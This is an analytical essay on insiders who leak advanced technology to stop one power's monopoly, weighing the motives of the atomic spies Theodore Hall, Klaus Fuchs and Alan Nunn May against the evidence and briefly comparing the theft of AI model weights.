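# Insiders who leak advanced technology to prevent one power's monopoly

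## What it means to leak technology for the sake of balance

Theodore Hall was a nineteen-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States was designing its atomic bomb. In the autumn of 1944 he gave Soviet intelligence a report on the work. Decades later he said he had feared what might happen if only one country had such a weapon. If that was his motive, his act was a balance-motivated leak, meaning an unauthorised transfer of technology by an insider who aims to prevent one power from monopolising it.

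An insider is a person with authorised access to the secret, such as an employee, a contractor or a partner. A hacker who breaks in from outside is not an insider, whatever their politics. The power is usually a state, though it can be a company or a bloc of allies. It has a monopoly when it alone possesses a decisive technology. The insider hopes to replace that monopoly with parity, where rivals have roughly equal capability. The best-documented cases involve nuclear weapons. Since 2023 insiders have also taken technology from AI companies, which raises the same questions about motive and effect.

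The reasoning rests on the balance of power, the idea that states are safer when none is strong enough to dominate the rest. A state that nobody can resist can bully or attack its neighbours with little to fear. Critics reply that the shift towards balance is itself dangerous, because a leader who sees a rival catching up may choose preventive war, an attack meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger.

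### Acts that look the same from outside

A leak is balance-motivated because of its purpose, which is the hardest part to observe. Two insiders could hand over the same drawings in the same way for quite different reasons.

The law is not much help in telling them apart. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, covers 209 people who committed espionage-related offences up to 2015. It distinguishes five types of offence: classic espionage, leaks, acting as an agent of a foreign government, breaking export controls, and economic espionage. These types depend on what a person took and who received it, and a leak meant to preserve a balance of power could fall under several of them.

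The absence of payment is not enough to distinguish leaking for the sake of balance from spying for pay, because an unpaid spy may have been caught before he could collect. Of the 94 people in Herbig's study who received nothing, the authorities intercepted 46 before they could deliver anything. Even someone who refuses money may have a motive other than balance. The Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook #1*, a translation of notes that the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev took from Soviet intelligence files, includes a 1944 report on a source in Britain code-named "Eric". He copied American atomic reports for Moscow and took offence when his handlers gave him more than his expenses. That rules out greed, but he could have wanted either a balance between the powers or a Soviet victory over the others.

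Loyalty to the recipient is the motive hardest to distinguish from a desire for balance, because a loyal spy and a balance-motivated insider do exactly the same thing on the day of the leak. But the spy wants the recipient to be strong and would welcome a leak that carried it past parity and into the lead, an outcome the balance-motivated insider ought to find as alarming as the original monopoly.

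Another motive falls between the two. In December 1944 Soviet officers in New York reported what David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, had told his wife. He said that the laboratory's leadership was openly keeping the work from the Russians, that the left-leaning staff resented this, and that some of them thought the Soviet Union, as the main ally, ought to know. This complaint is about how to treat a wartime ally, and it could motivate someone who had never thought about the balance of power.

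An insider who leaks technology for the sake of balance objects that nobody else has what the employer has. The employer may be acting lawfully and even decently, so there may be no wrongdoing to report. Whistleblowing, by contrast, is disclosing wrongdoing to an authority or the public. A whistleblower needs to reveal enough to prove the wrong, and the working parts of the technology seldom add to the proof. The balance-motivated insider has to pass on the technology itself, because a description of the project would do little to prevent a monopoly.

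Accidental exposure lacks the intention to create a balance. In *Why Spy Now?*, an article in the CIA's professional journal, Wilder (2017) calls it "spilling". The article separates it from espionage, in which a person secretly delivers information to a party working against their own country, and from leaking, in which a person makes information public. The wartime atomic spies fit this definition of espionage imperfectly, since the Soviet Union was then allied with the United States.

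### The usual list of motives

Intelligence officers commonly explain why people spy with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion and ego. The C sometimes stands for "compromise", which in practice means blackmail. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces the list in print to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

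Most of the categories are easy to illustrate. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames spied for money. Facing bankruptcy in 1985, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and sold names for $50,000, and over the following years he made an estimated $2.7 million. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than sixteen years out of conviction and drew only her government salary. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* describes both cases and adds that coercion tends to produce resentful agents who do the minimum. Harry Gold, the courier who carried atomic secrets from Los Alamos scientists to Soviet officers, illustrates ego. Alex Wellerstein's blog essay *Why spy?* (2015) describes him as a man who wanted approval so much that he needed no reward beyond encouragement. After his arrest, Gold wanted the FBI agents to like him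 too, so he told them everything.

Spies often fit more than one category. Herbig coded 109 of the 209 Americans as having more than one motive, and the share rose from about a third of those who began before 1980 to two thirds of those who began after 1990. Ames, the plainest case of greed, later said that the money mattered because of what it showed about him, which suggests that ego was also a motive. Petkus describes agents who accept payment but act mainly out of anger at a system that wounded their pride. Burkett, who wrote for people who recruit spies, calls the list's explanations superficial.

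Balance-motivated leaks fit the list only under "ideology", a word that covers both the communist who wants the Soviet Union to prevail and the physicist who wants no country to prevail. The historian John Earl Haynes distinguishes the two motives in Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, explaining that communist belief drove some of the atomic spies, while others reasoned that nuclear parity would prevent a nuclear war. Herbig's categories would group them together again, because "divided loyalties" means a commitment to another country *or cause* that a person puts before the United States.

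The psychology of espionage also offers little here. Wilder's earlier article *Why Spy?* (2017), originally classified, acknowledges a few heroic people for whom spying is a moral imperative they would rather avoid. It then sets them aside to focus on self-interested spies, as does her later article. The findings about narcissism, immaturity and personal crisis come from the self-interested spies. They may also apply to people who sincerely leak for the sake of balance, but the findings don't establish that.

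### What has to be true for the leak to be justified

An insider who defends a leak on grounds of balance is making three claims at once:

1. Motive: the insider really acted for balance.
2. Parity: the leak brought the other side to parity.
3. Safety: parity made things safer than the monopoly would have been.

Whether an insider sincerely wants a balance of power, whether the leak creates one, and whether that balance keeps the peace are separate questions. A sincere insider can hand over papers that the recipient cannot use or already has. A spy who cares only about money can bring about parity unintentionally, and deserves no credit if it then keeps the peace. A sincere insider's leak can also create parity but lead to an arms race with several close calls.

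The parity claim is a claim about cause, and a rival with good scientists and a determined government may reach parity without a leak, only later. If the rival would have needed ten years and the leak cut this to seven, the leak added three years of parity, and the case for it must rest mainly on what those three years caused or prevented. An insider who takes credit for all of the peace that followed is therefore claiming far too much, as is a prosecutor who blames the insider for the whole arms race.

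Judging whether a leak made the world safer also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the monopoly had lasted longer, which nobody can observe. The absence of war after the leak is some evidence that it helped, but weak evidence if war was unlikely anyway.

An insider's motive matters even if the outcome is good, partly because people have to judge an insider, or guard against one, before they know the outcome. Motive also affects what the insider does next. Someone who wants balance has a reason to stop once the sides are level, but a partisan or someone on a retainer does not.

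### Would they have leaked the other way?

The best test of whether a leaker wanted balance is whether they would have leaked in the opposite direction had the other side been ahead. A Los Alamos physicist who says that no country should have the bomb alone should also be willing to leak secrets to Washington if working in a Soviet laboratory while Moscow was winning the race. If that is hard to imagine, the physicist probably cared more about which country had the bomb than about how many did.

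The test rules out partisans, but a mercenary passes it because a mercenary will leak in any direction for a fee. Someone who believes that allies should share what they know might also pass. Money and alliance therefore have to be ruled out as motives on other grounds.

Asking whether an insider would also have leaked in the opposite direction can be too harsh a test. An insider might think monopoly bad in general but find this monopolist especially frightening, because its politics look unstable or its generals talk openly about striking first. Such a person might not have leaked the other way, or might have hesitated much longer, and it would be odd to call the fear insincere. But the justification has changed, because it now depends on a judgement about one particular government, and it is fair to ask whether the insider looked as hard at the government that received the technology.

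An insider's motive can't be tested by experiment, so the evidence has to be indirect. Balance is a more likely motive if the insider also voiced concern about the recipient's intentions, leaked only what parity required, or stopped when the gap closed. It is less likely if the insider had served the recipient before any monopoly existed.

Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime, because spies, once caught, come to see their own past intentions "in a changed and often generous light". She grants that for some of them the later account is the only one there is. Hall's best-known explanation has the weakness she describes, since it came decades after he leaked. The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, an Associated Press report from 1997, carries his written statement that during 1944 he had worried about an American monopoly. He was 71 when it appeared.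 Wellerstein regards the account "with a bit of suspicion" and remarks that balance of power was easier to invoke in 1997 than in 1944. By 1997 the Cold War had ended without a nuclear exchange and few people still wanted to defend Stalin, so balance had become easier to defend than any other reason a young left-wing physicist might have had.

The later account may still be true, and records from the time are slanted too. A volunteer talking to a Soviet officer had good reason to sound sympathetic to the Soviet Union, and the officer had reason to describe the new source to Moscow as reliable. A statement from the time is still stronger evidence, because its author did not yet know how events would turn out.

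### What an insider can actually hand over

Whether a leak produces parity depends heavily on the kind of knowledge it contains. Explicit knowledge, such as drawings, code and data, can be written down and copied. Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice, which documents convey poorly. A drawing gives the shape of an explosive charge, but people learn to cast the charge without air bubbles through many failed attempts.

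The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the historical record and bomb designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense have been uninvented, even if all the paperwork were still in the archive.

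A state also needs resources that leaked documents cannot supply. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives an incomplete list of what it takes to build a bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in several fields, money, institutions able to manage a huge construction project, and somewhere to test the result. Wellerstein writes that most of the work of building a nuclear weapon lies in making the fissile uranium or plutonium, and that although spies gave the Soviet programme some information on those processes, Soviet engineers had to work out most of it themselves.

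Training an AI model produces an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which are stored in files. Anyone who has the files can run the model, given enough chips and electricity. A copy of the weights is therefore closer to a finished weapon than to a blueprint. But it does not include the chips, or the developers' skill in training the next model, much of which is tacit.

### One rival or everyone

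An insider who has decided to break a monopoly must still choose who receives the technology. Giving it to one rival aims at a balance between two sides. The insider can at least assess that rival and hope it will guard the secret as closely as the first holder did. But because the transfer is secret, the monopolist does not know the monopoly is ending and has no reason to act more cautiously. Any restraint that parity brings therefore begins only when the rival reveals that it has the technology.

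When an insider publishes the technology, the former monopolist learns of it at once, along with everyone else, including small states, criminals and people with a grudge. The insider cannot withdraw the material or limit it to what parity requires. Publication may also do little to balance power, because those best able to use a published design already have the factories or computing power. The claim that leaking improves safety becomes harder to defend too, since an argument about two wary governments does not extend to an unlimited number of holders.

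A leak to everyone is better evidence of motive in one respect, because it is hard to accuse the insider of serving a particular foreign power. The rival explanation then tends to be ego. Wilder thinks that fame is often the main psychological reward for people who leak in public, and that the attention gratifies them even when nobody learns their names.

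## Ted Hall and the American atomic monopoly

Ted Hall chose to give the technology to a single rival nine months after he first saw Los Alamos. He had grown up in New York, where the Depression ruined his father's fur business. His brother Edward, an engineer eleven years older, took charge of his education and brought left-wing books into the house. Hall entered Queens College at fourteen and joined the Young Communist League there. He then moved to Harvard and roomed with Saville Sax, another League member, whose mother belonged to the Communist Party.

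One of Hall's Harvard teachers recommended him to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, and he arrived in New Mexico on 28 January 1944, aged eighteen. He passed the security check despite obvious Soviet sympathies, according to a 1997 Kirkus review of *Bombshell*, Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel's book about him. He was assigned to work on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by using explosives to squeeze the metal inwards. By that summer the German army was in retreat. Hall began to think that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union, according to the journalist Dave Lindorff in The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* (2022).

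### From a film office to the Soviet consulate

In October 1944 Hall took leave to spend his nineteenth birthday with his family in New York. He wanted to talk to an official Soviet representative but did not know any and was wary of the consulate, so he tried the office that distributed Soviet films. Its director told him that a military journalist should handle a military matter. That led him to Sergei Kurnakov, who wrote about the war for a Russian-language newspaper and also worked for Soviet intelligence. Kurnakov's report of their conversation on 23 October survives because Vassiliev copied it from the KGB's files into *Yellow Notebook No.1*.

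Kurnakov made small talk for almost an hour while Hall grew increasingly nervous. When Hall started biting his nails, Kurnakov showed him a newspaper clipping about American flying bombs and asked whether that was the trouble. Hall said it was much worse. He explained what an atomic bomb was and took out a neatly written report, with a list of the physicists working on the bomb. Kurnakov suspected a trap but took the report, and his wife went out on the pretext of shopping to see whether anyone was watching the building.

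After a few days Kurnakov still had not introduced Hall to any Soviet official, so Hall sent Sax to the consulate with a second copy of the report. In November the New York station cabled both young men's real names to Moscow, a lapse that later led the FBI to them. According to the same cable, Sax had suggested handing over the report. But Hall told Kurnakov that he had come to New York mainly to find a Soviet official, so Hall and Sax may have come up with the idea together.

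Sax made the first courier trip in the spring of 1945, travelling by bus because it looked natural for a student and cost half as much. When officials questioned him on arrival, he said he had come to look at the university. He stayed three days and attended several lectures. He copied Hall's notes onto a newspaper in milk, which serves as invisible ink, and burned the original. The officer who developed the newspaper in New York could not read some of the words, and the station complained to Moscow about the work involved.

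A second visit by Sax would have been hard to explain, so the station sent Lona Cohen, an American courier, with a doctor's note saying that she needed a long holiday. Hall postponed their meeting to 18 August. By then the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Moscow was demanding to know why its New York officers had nothing to report. According to Harold Jackson's obituary in The Guardian, reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*, Cohen ran into a security search at the railway station on her way home. She handed a guard the box of tissues containing Hall's notes while she hunted for her ticket, and got it back as she boarded.

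Hall's first report dealt mostly with the laboratory and its people. He described the weapon to Kurnakov as a kind of cannon inside a bomb, which fits the simpler uranium design, not the one he was working on. In 1945 he gave more, including a list of the project's sites, a short account of uranium enrichment methods, and details of the plutonium bomb. Albright and Kunstel concluded that he described implosion to the Soviets in late 1944, before anyone else did. The Soviet cables don't fit that date well, because they place Sax's trip in the spring. Klaus Fuchs, the other physicist spying at Los Alamos, had already handed over working notes in February. By July the station was telling Moscow that the reports from Hall, Fuchs and Greenglass mostly overlapped.

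### Why nobody prosecuted him

The Army withdrew Hall's security clearance in June 1946, though it did not suspect him of spying. Censors had noticed the left-wing publications in his post, and a letter in which his brother Edward's British wife jokingly asked for one of his bombs for Guy Fawkes Day. He left the Army with an honourable discharge and took a doctorate at the University of Chicago. In 1947 he married Joan Krakover, after telling her about his spying.

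Around 1950, American codebreakers in Venona, the programme that decrypted Soviet intelligence cables of the 1940s, read the cable that named Hall. In March 1951 FBI agents in Chicago questioned Hall and Sax separately for three hours. Hall said he had never given secret information to anyone and nobody had asked him to. Neither man confessed, and in February 1952 the FBI ended its constant surveillance of them. Hall moved to Cambridge in 1962 and spent the rest of his career on the microscopic analysis of biological tissue.

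The usual explanation for the lack of charges against Ted Hall is that the cables were the only evidence and the government would not reveal them. Former intelligence officials gave this explanation in The Moscow Times' *US Files Reveal Extent of Soviet Infiltration*, although Moscow already knew about the codebreaking from its agent Kim Philby. Lindorff finds this unconvincing. He argues from an FBI file on Ted's brother, Edward, that the Air Force protected Ted to keep Edward, who was designing its missile engines. The FBI interviewed Edward in June 1951, and by August the Air Force had promoted him to lieutenant colonel. He later created the Minuteman, a nuclear missile aimed at the Soviet Union.

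The promotion shows that the Air Force trusted Edward, but not that anyone ordered the FBI to leave Ted alone. Peter Kuznick, a historian whom Lindorff quotes, points out that prosecutors convicted Julius Rosenberg, the organiser of a Soviet spy ring in New York, without disclosing the cables. But they had witnesses against Rosenberg. Harry Gold had confessed and led the FBI to Greenglass, who named Rosenberg as his recruiter. Gold had never carried anything for Hall, so his testimony was useless in Hall's case, as Wellerstein explains. This difference in evidence is enough to explain why Hall was not prosecuted, even if the Air Force was glad of the result.

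### What Hall said in 1944

Kurnakov asked Hall why he thought he should reveal American secrets for the sake of the Soviet Union. Hall replied that it was "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". Since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, he said, the Soviet Union ought to know that it existed and keep up with its progress, so that it would not face blackmail at the peace conference. He added that the fate of his generation depended on the Soviet Union.

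Hall gave two reasons here. One was fear of blackmail at a peace conference, which is a worry about unequal power and is close to what he said fifty years later. The other was that he trusted the Soviet Union above all other countries, which is a partisan's reason. His account may also contain a trace of the complaint Greenglass reported, that the Americans were keeping secrets from an ally. Hall certainly heard that complaint. Early in 1945 his roommate at Los Alamos, Roy Glauber, grumbled about the secrecy and said he would tell the Soviets himself if he had the chance. When Hall hinted that he had already done something of the kind, Glauber retracted what he had said, and he moved out two weeks later.

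These words come from Kurnakov's report in Russian, which Vassiliev copied by hand and others translated back into English, so they are not exactly Hall's. Kurnakov also had an interest in presenting his visitor as a friend of the Soviet Union, but he included a good deal that did not support that picture. He wrote that he could not make out Hall's current politics. He also reported that Hall had cooled towards the Young Communist League because he found its leaders narrow-minded, and that Hall worried people would have nothing left to strive for once communism had made everyone's life good. An officer inventing a loyal recruit would probably have left this out, and a recruit who was only flattering him would not have voiced such doubts. The report is therefore fairly good evidence of what Hall thought.

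### What he said afterwards

Hall's next statement was to his wife, Joan. In a 2003 memoir quoted by Spartacus Educational, she recalled asking him in 1947 why he had done it. He said he had feared that the United States "might become a very reactionary power after the war" and use a nuclear monopoly to dictate to everyone else. He later told her in more detail that the Depression had ended only because of the war, that it might return with peace, and that it might then bring a Nazi-style takeover in America. If her memory is right, he was talking about monopoly within three years of the leak and long before he had any public reputation to protect. But she wrote this down 56 years after the conversation, after years of defending him.

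Hall spoke publicly only after the Venona cables were released in 1995 and journalists matched him to the code name "Mlad". In statements he wrote for *Bombshell* in 1997, he said he had worried that an American monopoly would be dangerous "if there should be a postwar depression", The Spokesman-Review reported. He said he had expected only a brief contact with a Soviet agent, to tell the Soviets that the project existed. But according to Kurnakov's report, Hall offered at their first meeting to arrange further meetings and report on the experiments as they progressed.

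He also conceded in 1997 that he had got some things wrong, above all "the nature of the Soviet state", but he still thought that his younger self had "the right end of the stick". In his interview for CNN's television history of the Cold War, recorded in 1998, he no longer mentioned the Soviet state. He said he gave the secrets away because "there should be no monopoly, which could turn one nation into a menace". Jackson's obituary mentions a radio interview in which he went further and said he had no interest in helping the Soviet Union, only in helping the world.

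Hall was more candid in another memorandum from 1997. He wrote that he had believed the socialist economic system had achieved great things in production, schooling and health care. He had seen wartime politics as good guys against bad guys, with Roosevelt's supporters at one end of the good side and communists at the other. He had thought the danger he was guarding against would probably never arise, and that he was reducing it further at little risk to himself. He sounds more like a young man who thought he was on the same side as both great powers than someone weighing one against the other.

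Kurnakov's report partly counters Wellerstein's suspicion that Hall's talk of a balance of power was an old man's rationalisation. Hall already feared in October 1944 what one side could do with a weapon the other side lacked, so he did not invent that fear after the Cold War.

But the report also supports Wellerstein, because it shows that Hall's best-known statements repeated the part of his 1944 answer that had aged well and left out his claim that the Soviet Union was the only country that could be trusted. His later accounts describe a fear that America would become fascist. He didn't mention this fear to Kurnakov, though he may have had it without saying so. No document can settle how much ego motivated him, either. Wellerstein places Hall somewhere between ideology and ego, and tells his students that they have all met this teenager, the clever one who is sure he has the world figured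 out. Hall later said much the same, calling his younger self "far too sure of myself".

### If the Soviet Union had been ahead

Hall's words to Kurnakov suggest that he would have preferred the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb and, because that was impossible, wanted it at least to keep level. They are the only evidence from the time, and they give no reason to think he would have leaked secrets to Washington if he had worked in a Soviet laboratory that was winning the race.

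Hall's later explanation makes him a different kind of case, an insider who feared one particular monopolist. The fear was understandable in a Jewish teenager who had watched fascism spread across Europe during a depression. But it meant he should have examined the Soviet Union as closely as his own country, and he doesn't seem to have done so. When Kurnakov asked how he had taken the Communist Party's changes of line, Hall said he had come to terms with the 1939 pact in which Stalin agreed not to fight Hitler, which was a large concession for someone whose great fear was fascism.

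In Hall's defence, the test assumes two rivals, but in 1944 the United States and the Soviet Union were allies. If he believed that American liberals and Soviet communists belonged to one broad front, he may never have asked himself which side he would restrain if it got ahead. He later admitted that he had misjudged the Soviet state, so a better-informed Hall might have feared a Soviet monopoly just as much. That would be a reason to think better of the principles he held later in life, but it would not change what he was acting on in 1944.

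His conduct does not settle the matter. According to Jackson's obituary of Hall, he stayed in touch with Soviet intelligence until late 1949, just after the first Soviet atomic test, and then broke off contact. That timing fits an insider who wanted only balance, but Jackson attributes the break to a growing distaste for the military uses of nuclear physics. The journalist Ron Ridenour, describing Hall's taped account, says the contact lasted nearly two years, which would put its end around the time Hall lost his clearance. On either account, Hall had few secrets left to withhold when contact ended, because he had left the laboratory in 1946.

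### The defence of Hall since 2022

Hall died in 1999, and the fullest public defences of him came more than twenty years later. Steve James's documentary *A Compassionate Spy* opened at the Venice Film Festival in 2022. Lindorff was one of its producers, and Joan Hall, then in her nineties, is its main witness. According to CovertAction Magazine, the film also uses a video that Hall made for the "historical record" at his lawyer's suggestion. James told the story again on a podcast, Spyscape's *The Compassionate Spy*, which presents Hall as spying out of compassion for the world and its people, with no thought of personal gain. Hall seems to have wanted nothing for himself, but that rules out only greed as a motive, and the film's own material shows his warmth towards the Soviet side. In one tape he tells Joan that the Russians he dealt with were charming, funny and "not authoritarian at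 all".

Lindorff followed the film with a book, *Spy for No Country* (2023), whose title denies that Hall was working for Moscow. In ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), he summarised Hall's reasoning as being that Germany was beaten, the United States was about to emerge from the war as the only nuclear power, and only another country with the bomb could stop it from using its own. This attributes to Hall at eighteen the argument he made in old age. Kurnakov's report supports the part about fearing American power but not the title's "no country", since Hall named the Soviet Union and said why he trusted it.

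One defence of Hall concerns the results of his leak rather than his motive. Lindorff argues in The Nation that American planners in the late 1940s were seriously preparing a pre-emptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, that the early Soviet bomb thwarted them, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. He gives the Hall brothers some of the credit. Hall himself suggested that without a Soviet bomb the United States might have used atomic weapons against China around 1950. If he had helped to prevent that, he told Albright and Kunstel, "I accept the charge". Lindorff concedes that Hall was wrong on one major point. Hall had assumed that a stand-off would lead both countries to ban nuclear weapons, as they had banned germ and chemical weapons, but an arms race followed.

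The main historians on the other side made their case before the film and the book appeared, and against the atomic spies in general. Haynes and Klehr (2017), in *Venona*, argue that espionage gave Stalin the bomb several years sooner and more cheaply, and that he was bolder in his diplomacy because he knew it would. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes describes Hall simply as a young communist who volunteered. He thinks it mattered a great deal that the bomb reached Stalin rather than one of his successors, and he counts this among the causes of the Korean War.

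Haynes's objection is a problem for Hall's 1944 justification, which rested partly on the character of the government that would receive the leak. Lindorff can avoid the objection because he argues that a Soviet bomb would deter Washington whoever ruled in Moscow. That may be a better argument for what Hall did, but Hall gave Kurnakov a different one.

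## Klaus Fuchs, Alan Nunn May and Melita Norwood

Britain was a partner in the American bomb project, and Soviet intelligence had sources on the British side before Hall arrived at Los Alamos. Three of them, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Alan Nunn May and the secretary Melita Norwood, are often grouped with Hall as people who spied so that no country would hold the bomb alone. Only Nunn May is known to have given that reason when the authorities first questioned him.

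### A communist in the British project

Fuchs was born in Germany in 1911, the son of a Lutheran pastor who later became a Quaker. As a student he moved from the Social Democrats to the Communist Party. In 1933 he was on a train to a secret meeting of anti-Nazi students when he read that the Reichstag, the German parliament building, had burned. He took the hammer and sickle badge out of his coat and went into hiding. The party told him to finish his studies abroad, because it would need qualified people to build a Soviet Germany once the Nazis were gone. The writer Rebecca West told this story in an account reprinted in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report for the US Congress by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

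Fuchs reached Britain in 1933 and took doctorates at Bristol and Edinburgh. In 1940, with a German invasion expected, Britain interned him as an enemy alien and sent him to a camp in Canada. After his release, the physicist Rudolf Peierls asked him to help with war work that turned out to be research on the atomic bomb. British officials knew that the Gestapo had listed Fuchs as a communist, but they discounted the report because, as Prime Minister Clement Attlee later told Parliament, the Gestapo accused everybody of being one.

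By 1942 Fuchs had offered his services to Soviet intelligence through a communist acquaintance. At first he handed over only papers he had written himself. His speciality was gaseous diffusion, which separates the kind of uranium a bomb needs by forcing uranium gas through very fine barriers. In December 1943 he joined a British team in New York that was helping to design the American diffusion plant, and from August 1944 to June 1946 he worked at Los Alamos. He then became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and continued to pass information to Moscow, including some about the hydrogen bomb. Harry Gold, his American courier, later said that for his first meeting in London Fuchs was to stand outside an Underground station carrying five books tied with string in one hand and two in the other.

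American codebreakers found Fuchs in Soviet messages from 1944 under the cover name "Rest", and investigators identified him in August 1949, according to AFSA (1950), the US military's codebreaking agency. As in Hall's case, the decrypted cables could not be used in public, according to an account of the trial by Y-12, a former Manhattan Project plant. A summary of his MI5 file at The National Archives states that his conviction rested solely on his confession. Like Hall, Fuchs denied the spying at first, but he then confessed and was sentenced to fourteen years in prison.

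### What Fuchs confessed

Fuchs dictated his statement to the MI5 interrogator William Skardon on 27 January 1950, and a court heard part of it two weeks later. He said that he decided to inform Russia when he learned what the work was for. He did not hesitate to give everything he had, because at the time he had "complete confidence in Russian policy". He also believed that the Western allies had "deliberately allowed Germany and Russia to fight each other to death".

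The first of these reasons is partisan. The second is a grievance about the conduct of the war. It could have led Fuchs to a concern for the balance of power, since someone who thinks the West wants the Soviet Union severely weakened might well fear what the West would do with a bomb. But in the passage read in court, he accused Britain and America of betraying an ally and did not mention what either might do later with a monopoly.

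Fuchs began to have doubts after the war. He disapproved of many Soviet actions, though he still believed that Russia would build a new world and that he would take part in it. He said it had become clear that the time when Russia would "spread influence all over Europe" was far away, so he had to decide whether he could go on handing over information without being sure he was right. This is hard to reconcile with a wish for balance. A man who wanted two equal powers would have been relieved that Soviet domination of Europe was distant, but Fuchs described it as a reason why his double life had become hard to sustain.

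In the closing part of his statement, which The National Archives has published as *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs said he had thought at first that he would only tell the Soviet authorities that work on a bomb was under way, but they asked for more and he agreed. He described giving them the principle of the plutonium bomb's design as "the worst I have done". At Harwell he began to select what he passed on, a process that "went up and down with my inner struggles", and he last handed over material in February or March 1949.

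Fuchs stopped spying, by his own account, because he no longer trusted the Soviet Union. The first Soviet test was still several months away, so he did not stop because the two sides had drawn level. His reason reflects well on his conscience, but it is also consistent with his spying having depended on that trust from the beginning.

Fuchs does not object to one country holding the bomb in either the passage read in court or the archive's extract. The omission is significant because the argument would have made him look better, and Nunn May had already used it in public. The first press reports didn't attribute that argument to Fuchs either. In a broadcast on the day of the hearing, preserved by Bill Downs CBS (2017), the reporter summed up Fuchs's motive as a belief that Russia was building a new world.

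Later accounts also attribute a wish for balance to Fuchs. *The Man Who Stole the H-Bomb*, a newspaper feature by Hassel for the twenty-fifth anniversary of the case, quotes his confession as calling the bomb "too dangerous" to leave "in the hands of one nation". Hassel dates the arrest to March 1950, a month late, so his quotations may also be unreliable. More recently, *I Never Saw Myself as a Spy*, an article by Beere in a student history journal, quotes Fuchs as saying while awaiting trial that atomic knowledge should not be "the private property of any one country". Beere gives no source. The line is very similar to a question from 1946, when Nunn May's barrister asked a witness whether scientists felt that such discoveries "ought not to be the secrets of any one country".

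Fuchs may have come to accept the argument for a balance of power. After his release in 1959 he settled in East Germany. When a reporter there asked why he had passed on the secrets, he replied, "I don't wish to say anything about that," according to Time's *East Germany*. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his 1997 memoir that Fuchs told him in old age that a weapon of such power ought to be available to the great powers equally. If Wolf reported him accurately, Fuchs was clearly making the case for balance, but he did so more than thirty years after his confession, to a spymaster, in a country that honoured him.

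Wellerstein puts Fuchs's motive down to "Ideology, all the way", and Fuchs's confession supports this. A CIA officer reached a similar view in a 2021 review criticising Nancy Thorndike Greenspan's sympathetic biography, *Atomic Spy*. The reviewer points out that Fuchs was indignant about Britain's compromises with Hitler but accepted Stalin's pact with him as pragmatic. Hall had accepted the pact on the same grounds. Fuchs had risked his life for the Communist Party before anyone knew that a bomb was possible, and it is very hard to imagine him giving Soviet designs to Washington.

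### Nunn May and "the safety of mankind"

Alan Nunn May was a Cambridge-trained physicist who joined the British project in 1942 and moved to its Montreal laboratory in January 1943. The laboratory worked on reactors, which make plutonium. He visited the Chicago laboratory where the Americans were working on the same problems, and by October 1944 he had spent more time there than any other British physicist. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, did not suspect May but disliked one visitor knowing so much, and in the spring of 1945 he refused to let him come back.

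Nunn May gave a Soviet officer in Montreal a written report on atomic research and two samples of uranium. One was about a milligram of slightly enriched uranium-235 in a small glass tube. The other was about a tenth of a milligram of uranium-233, a rarer form that can also fuel a bomb, on a piece of platinum foil. Soviet intelligence thought the samples important enough to have an officer fly them to Moscow.

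On 5 September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed a spy ring that included Nunn May. The papers contained instructions for Nunn May to meet a contact near the British Museum, so the British let him return to London in the hope of catching the contact. The meeting never took place. Detectives questioned Nunn May in February 1946, and he signed a statement.

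Alan Nunn May said he had given "very careful consideration" to making sure that the "development of atomic energy was not confined to U. S. A." He had therefore made the painful decision, he said, to pass on general information and make sure it was taken seriously. He said he acted only because he felt it was "a contribution I could make to the safety of mankind", and certainly not for gain.

Nunn May's statement is better evidence of a wish for balance than anything in Fuchs's, and in one respect better than Hall's words to Kurnakov. He named the monopoly he objected to about a year after the event, before anyone knew how the Cold War would turn out. He also said he had missed the London meeting because secret contacts were no longer appropriate now that governments had officially released information and international control of atomic energy was possible. Someone who only wanted to end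 a monopoly would stop for those reasons.

There are reasons to doubt Nunn May's explanation for missing the meeting, though. It was convenient, and he gave it to policemen who already knew a good deal. A few weeks before he died in January 2003, he dictated a fuller account to a step-granddaughter. According to Brian Cathcart's summary in The Independent's *Alan Nunn May* (2003), it confirmed long-held suspicions that someone had tipped Nunn May off. If so, he stayed away from the British Museum because going was dangerous, whatever he thought about international control.

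The dictated account also gives a different reason for first contacting Soviet intelligence. While still in Britain, he had read a secret American report warning, wrongly, that Germany might be able to make a "dirty bomb" that would spread radioactive poison over a wide area. He contacted Soviet intelligence because he thought the Russians were in even more danger than the West. When an agent approached him in Montreal near the end of the war and asked about the atomic bomb, he thought the Soviets "ought to be informed". In the account, he also admitted for the first time that he had been a member of the Communist Party.

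Nunn May had also done more than supply general information. He borrowed secret documents, many of them American, from the laboratory's library and lent them to the agent, who had them copied in Ottawa and returned them. This continued even after Hiroshima, though Nunn May said he had only wanted the Soviet government to know that the bomb existed and take it seriously, which by then it plainly did.

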